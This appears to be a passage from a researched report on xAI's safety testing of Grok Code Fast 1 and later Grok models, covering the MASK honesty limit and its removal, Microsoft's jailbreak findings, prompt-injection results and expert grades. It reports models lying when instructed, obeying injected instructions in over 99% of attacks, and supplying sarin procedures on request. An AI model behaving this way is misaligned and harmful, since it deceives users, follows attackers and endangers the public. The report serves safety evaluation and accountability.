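Lying on an employer's behalf is also a problem in itself. A business could have used the API to build a sales assistant on Grok Code Fast 1, and customers would have had reason to distrust what it told them. The framework describes a further check on such behaviour: the public can see Grok's answers on X and complain about them. The coding model lacked this check because xAI offered it through its API and partner companies.

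### What became of the limit

xAI first floated the number in its February 2025 draft, as an example beside a placeholder, and adopted it in August. In September it released Grok 4 Fast, which met the limit with reasoning on and exceeded it with reasoning off, even after xAI added the instruction to be honest. The RMF doesn't say whether every mode of a model has to comply.

By November xAI was no longer relying on the prompt alone. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training a model to be honest reduces deception and that xAI had trained Grok 4.1 this way.

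The next revision of the policy, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), came out on 30 December, three months after the press report. It keeps both numerical limits and the exception. On paper, two additions would make another score of 71.9% harder to overlook. The staff responsible for each risk must carry out periodic audits, and the framework lists automatic alerts for breached thresholds among its ways of detecting incidents.

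xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 27% on a "modified version" of MASK but doesn't describe the modification. It also lists 43% for Grok 4, the same figure as in August 2025. If xAI reused the old result instead of running Grok 4 again, the comparison is between two different versions of the test. xAI gives no score for the mode in which several copies of Grok 4.20 work together, because MASK's system prompts interfere with the copies' own instructions.

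xAI dropped the limit in June 2026. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) doesn't mention MASK and sets no numerical limit on dishonesty or on restricted questions. It refers to thresholds and risk tiers without publishing them, and the final decision also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI still cited this version in August, writing that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge in biology and chemistry, but outsiders can't check that claim against the published text.

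The 2026 cards use a version of MASK called MASK-Rectified, which has a different grading rule. A false statement no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and is aware of it. There is a good argument for the change, since a lie requires an intention to be believed, and a model may well realise that it doesn't work for a zoo. Ren and colleagues had tried to leave out obvious role-play when they wrote the questions, but xAI evidently thought that some remained. The drawback is that a real zoo could give a model exactly those instructions, and the tourist who received the answer wouldn't know that the model was acting.

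On the new version, Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% and Grok 4.6 scored 1.90%. xAI hasn't published a score for either model under the original rule, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall comes from more honest models rather than the change in grading.

| Model | Date of result | Version of MASK | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | March 2025 | Original | 63.0% |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | Original | 43% |
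| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | Original | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning on | September 2025 | Original | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning off | September 2025 | Original | 63% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | Modified | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Rectified | 1.90% |

The score's status has also changed, from a condition of deployment in August 2025 to what xAI calls, in the Grok 4.5 card, "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

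California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on transparency in advanced AI, on 29 September 2025, a month after the release of Grok Code Fast 1. The Information reported that the law would require the largest AI companies to follow their own safety and cybersecurity policies.

In the December framework, xAI adopts the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law, which covers a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Under that version, releasing a model with a score of 71.9% could have raised a legal question as well as embarrassed xAI, which would probably have relied on the exception for beneficial releases. The June version has no published limit to exceed. A law that holds companies to their own policies gives them a motive to promise less, but it may not be the reason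 for this change, since xAI took much of the new text's terminology from a European Union code of practice.

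## What outside testers and reviewers found

Microsoft tested Grok Code Fast 1 for its Azure cloud service and judged it much less favourably than xAI did. Its catalogue entry for the model calls it "less safe than other models evaluated and offered through Azure Direct", the range that Microsoft sells and supports itself. Microsoft found a higher risk that the model would produce hateful, sexual or violent content, glorify self-harm, or be successfully jailbroken. The warning deserves some weight because Microsoft was trying to sell the model. This appears to be the only published outside safety test of it.

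Microsoft requires customers to add safety instructions to the system prompt and to use Azure AI Content Safety, its filtering service. It says these measures "will probably not mitigate all the risks", partly because the model may produce kinds of harm the filter doesn't cover. It therefore tells customers to run their own tests before building the model into a product.

### How Microsoft scores safety

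The warning contains no figures. Microsoft puts the scores in a separate benchmark tab and in a chart that it says shows "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" than for other models.

The word "jailbreak" is puzzling here. Microsoft's documentation says that its public safety ranking uses HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful responses in seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and copyright violations. Microsoft sends these prompts to the model directly, with no attack strategy and with Azure's filters off. Its "attack success rate" is therefore the share of plain harmful requests that the model carries out. If the chart uses these scores, the problem is more basic than weak resistance to jailbreaks, because the model carries out harmful requests without being tricked.

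Microsoft's warning lists jailbreaks separately from harmful content, so the company may also have run tests with real attacks, but the ranking's documentation doesn't describe any such tests. Writing for Microsoft, Liu (2025) acknowledges in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* that HarmBench covers a limited set of topics and that such benchmarks can make a model look safer or less safe than it is in real use.

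### Why xAI and Microsoft could both be right

xAI reported that the model answered 0% of harmful requests, even under jailbreaks. That is compatible with Microsoft's finding, mainly because the two companies tested for different harms. xAI's refusal set covers twelve categories of serious crime, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drug production and attacks on infrastructure. Hate speech, glorification of self-harm and ordinary adult content aren't among them. A model could follow xAI's policy perfectly and still do badly on much of the content that worried Microsoft.

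The wording of the requests probably matters too. xAI trained the model to refuse only when criminal intent is clear, so its training favours answering a HarmBench prompt that asks for something harmful without giving a reason.

Microsoft also judged the model against others, whereas xAI scored it on its own. Microsoft's comparison group consists of models that Azure sells directly, which Microsoft evaluates under its own standards, and excludes Anthropic's models. If the other models in the group are very safe, the least safe one might still refuse most harmful requests. But the choice of comparison can't explain the whole difference between the two results, because a success rate significantly higher than another model's can't be zero. Some prompts must have worked for Microsoft that xAI either didn't try or tried under different conditions.

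Neither company names the jailbreaks it used. xAI trained the model to resist common jailbreaks, so if it tested with the same ones, a score of 0% is little evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft tested the model with all of xAI's safeguards. xAI says that every production deployment includes its fixed safety prompt, which should cover Azure. Microsoft says that its version of a later model, Grok 4.1, has a safety prompt that customers can't disable, but its entry for the coding model includes no such statement. xAI's input filters are a separate model, and Azure may have hosted the coding model without them.

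Without a safety prompt, a model could be much more vulnerable to attack. CyberScoop reported that when the security company SplxAI tested Grok 4 without added security instructions, the model obeyed hostile instructions in over 99% of prompt injection attacks. xAI later measured a rate of 2% on the AgentDojo benchmark with its safety prompt in place. The prompt may account for only part of that gap, because the tests differed and xAI had strengthened Grok 4's safeguards in the meantime.

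Microsoft also raised concerns about other Grok models. It found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, and later published an almost identical warning about the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast. The Grok 4 finding weakens xAI's use of that model as a reassuring comparison, because matching its safeguards would have meant meeting only a low standard.

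Microsoft's finding weakens the first step in xAI's argument, that safety training reduces the risk of misuse, because a jailbreak that produces hateful text may also work on a question about weapons. The finding doesn't refute the "low risk" verdict, since hateful or sexual text is much less harmful than the mass-casualty events in xAI's framework.

### Safeguards without reported human attacks

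Few people publicly reviewed the Grok Code Fast 1 card. Coverage of the launch dealt mostly with speed and price, and the main criticism of the card concerned the MASK limit. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch wrote the most detailed criticism of xAI's testing, but it was about the Grok 4 card. A review of a model card is limited to what the company disclosed, so it can't show how the model behaves or whether the company ran tests it didn't report.

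In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman mainly objects that xAI relied on safeguards without showing that they could withstand a determined attacker. xAI reported no red-teaming, in which people try to break a model's safeguards and change their approach as they learn what works.

A model's average score against a fixed set of jailbreaks is a poor measure of its security. If a model resists 99 out of 100 jailbreaks but the remaining one works on every question, an attacker who finds it can use it each time. Stein-Perlman therefore wanted xAI to watch for successful attacks and respond quickly, but he saw no plan for doing so.

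After xAI had published the Grok 4 card, he also asked the model directly for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent, and it still complied. It later stopped complying, apparently because xAI had begun to filter certain words and the model sometimes refused. He suspected that xAI's refusal set was too unrealistic to catch such a request.

Later evidence supports his concern about determined attackers. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested.

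Much of the criticism also applies to the coding model's card. xAI reused the refusal set and again reported no human red-teaming. It also did not test the model's nuclear and radiological knowledge or its ability to do AI research, two gaps that Stein-Perlman noted in the Grok 4 card. The second gap is arguably more relevant to a coding model, since much AI research consists of writing and running code.

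The objection about relying on safeguards is weaker for the coding model, because xAI also argued that the model was less capable, so its case depended less on safeguards. The sarin result can't be extended to the coding model without a new test. The two models had the same chemical filters, which makes a similar failure plausible, but Stein-Perlman reports no such test.

### The passage that xAI removed

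When xAI deleted the UK AI Security Institute's name from the Grok 4 card, it also deleted a paragraph about the institute's findings, which Stein-Perlman preserved in a footnote. According to that paragraph, Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk of assisting a non-expert" in creating a chemical or biological weapon, as did other leading models. The institute also found that Grok 4 fell short of a human professional in a realistic hacking test that required chaining several exploits with little guidance.

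xAI had therefore kept the reassuring result and removed the worrying one. The effect was smaller than it sounds, because the card still described Grok 4's biology capabilities as far above human expert baselines. Readers lost the independent confirmation, and with it the specific point about people without training. Stein-Perlman called the edit "somewhat suspicious" but said he didn't know what had happened.

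The coding model's card cites no outside testing, so xAI can't be accused of removing any from it, but the deleted finding still bears on the card's argument. If an unprotected Grok 4 could plausibly help a non-expert make a weapon, a model isn't safe just because it is weaker than Grok 4. How much weaker also matters, and xAI's benchmarks don't show how capable a model has to be to become dangerous.

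### Expert grades for the company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety. xAI got a D in the institute's *AI Safety Index* published in December 2025, ranking fourth of eight companies. In the July 2026 edition, it got an F and ranked seventh of nine.

| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
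|---|---|---|
| Overall | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | D | D- |
| Current harms | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C | D |

In December the institute credited xAI for publishing a formal framework with numerical limits. It also noted that xAI's model cards gave slightly more detail than Meta's on test set-ups and benchmark scores, though both companies gave much less than the leading companies. It criticized the framework mainly for covering few risks and not specifying what would happen if a model exceeded a limit.

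The Future of Life Institute was blunter in July, writing that "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions" and that xAI's limits were therefore "effectively non-binding". xAI had already given an example when it released Grok Code Fast 1 despite the MASK limit.

Some of the fall from D to F could come from changes in the index. The institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel shrank from eight experts to seven. But six of the seven had served on the earlier panel, and the top three companies' scores barely moved, so stricter grading overall is unlikely to explain the whole fall. xAI also answered the institute's survey for the 2025 edition but not for the 2026 edition.

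The grades provide very little information about this card. They combine more than thirty indicators, including whistleblower protections and the watermarking of AI output. Even the risk assessment grade covers only companies' flagship models, and xAI's flagship at the time was Grok 4. The grades are more useful as evidence that experts who looked at xAI's wider record also found that the company enforced its limits weakly.

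### Whether people used it for coding

xAI discounted the dishonesty score because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, provide some evidence on this from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. In late 2025, Grok Code Fast 1 handled more traffic than any other reasoning model on the service, even with free launch access excluded.

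From May to November, programming usually made up the large majority of the text that xAI's models processed there, often over 80%. In late November the mix broadened to include more role-play and academic work, around the time some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free. These figures cover all of xAI's models, so the shift may have had little to do with the coding model.

The data broadly support xAI's expectation, but they measure shares of text rather than of requests. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming prompts across the service were three to four times as long as general-purpose ones. If this held for xAI's models, programming's 80% share of the text would amount to only 50% to 57% of the requests. Even a small share of the busiest reasoning model's traffic could include many people who weren't writing code.

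OpenRouter classified only about 0.25% of prompts and responses, using at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, so it could have misjudged some long conversations. Its figures also exclude use through GitHub Copilot, which was presumably nearly all coding, so they may understate coding's share. xAI was probably right that coding would dominate, but the data can't establish that general use was rare enough to ignore.
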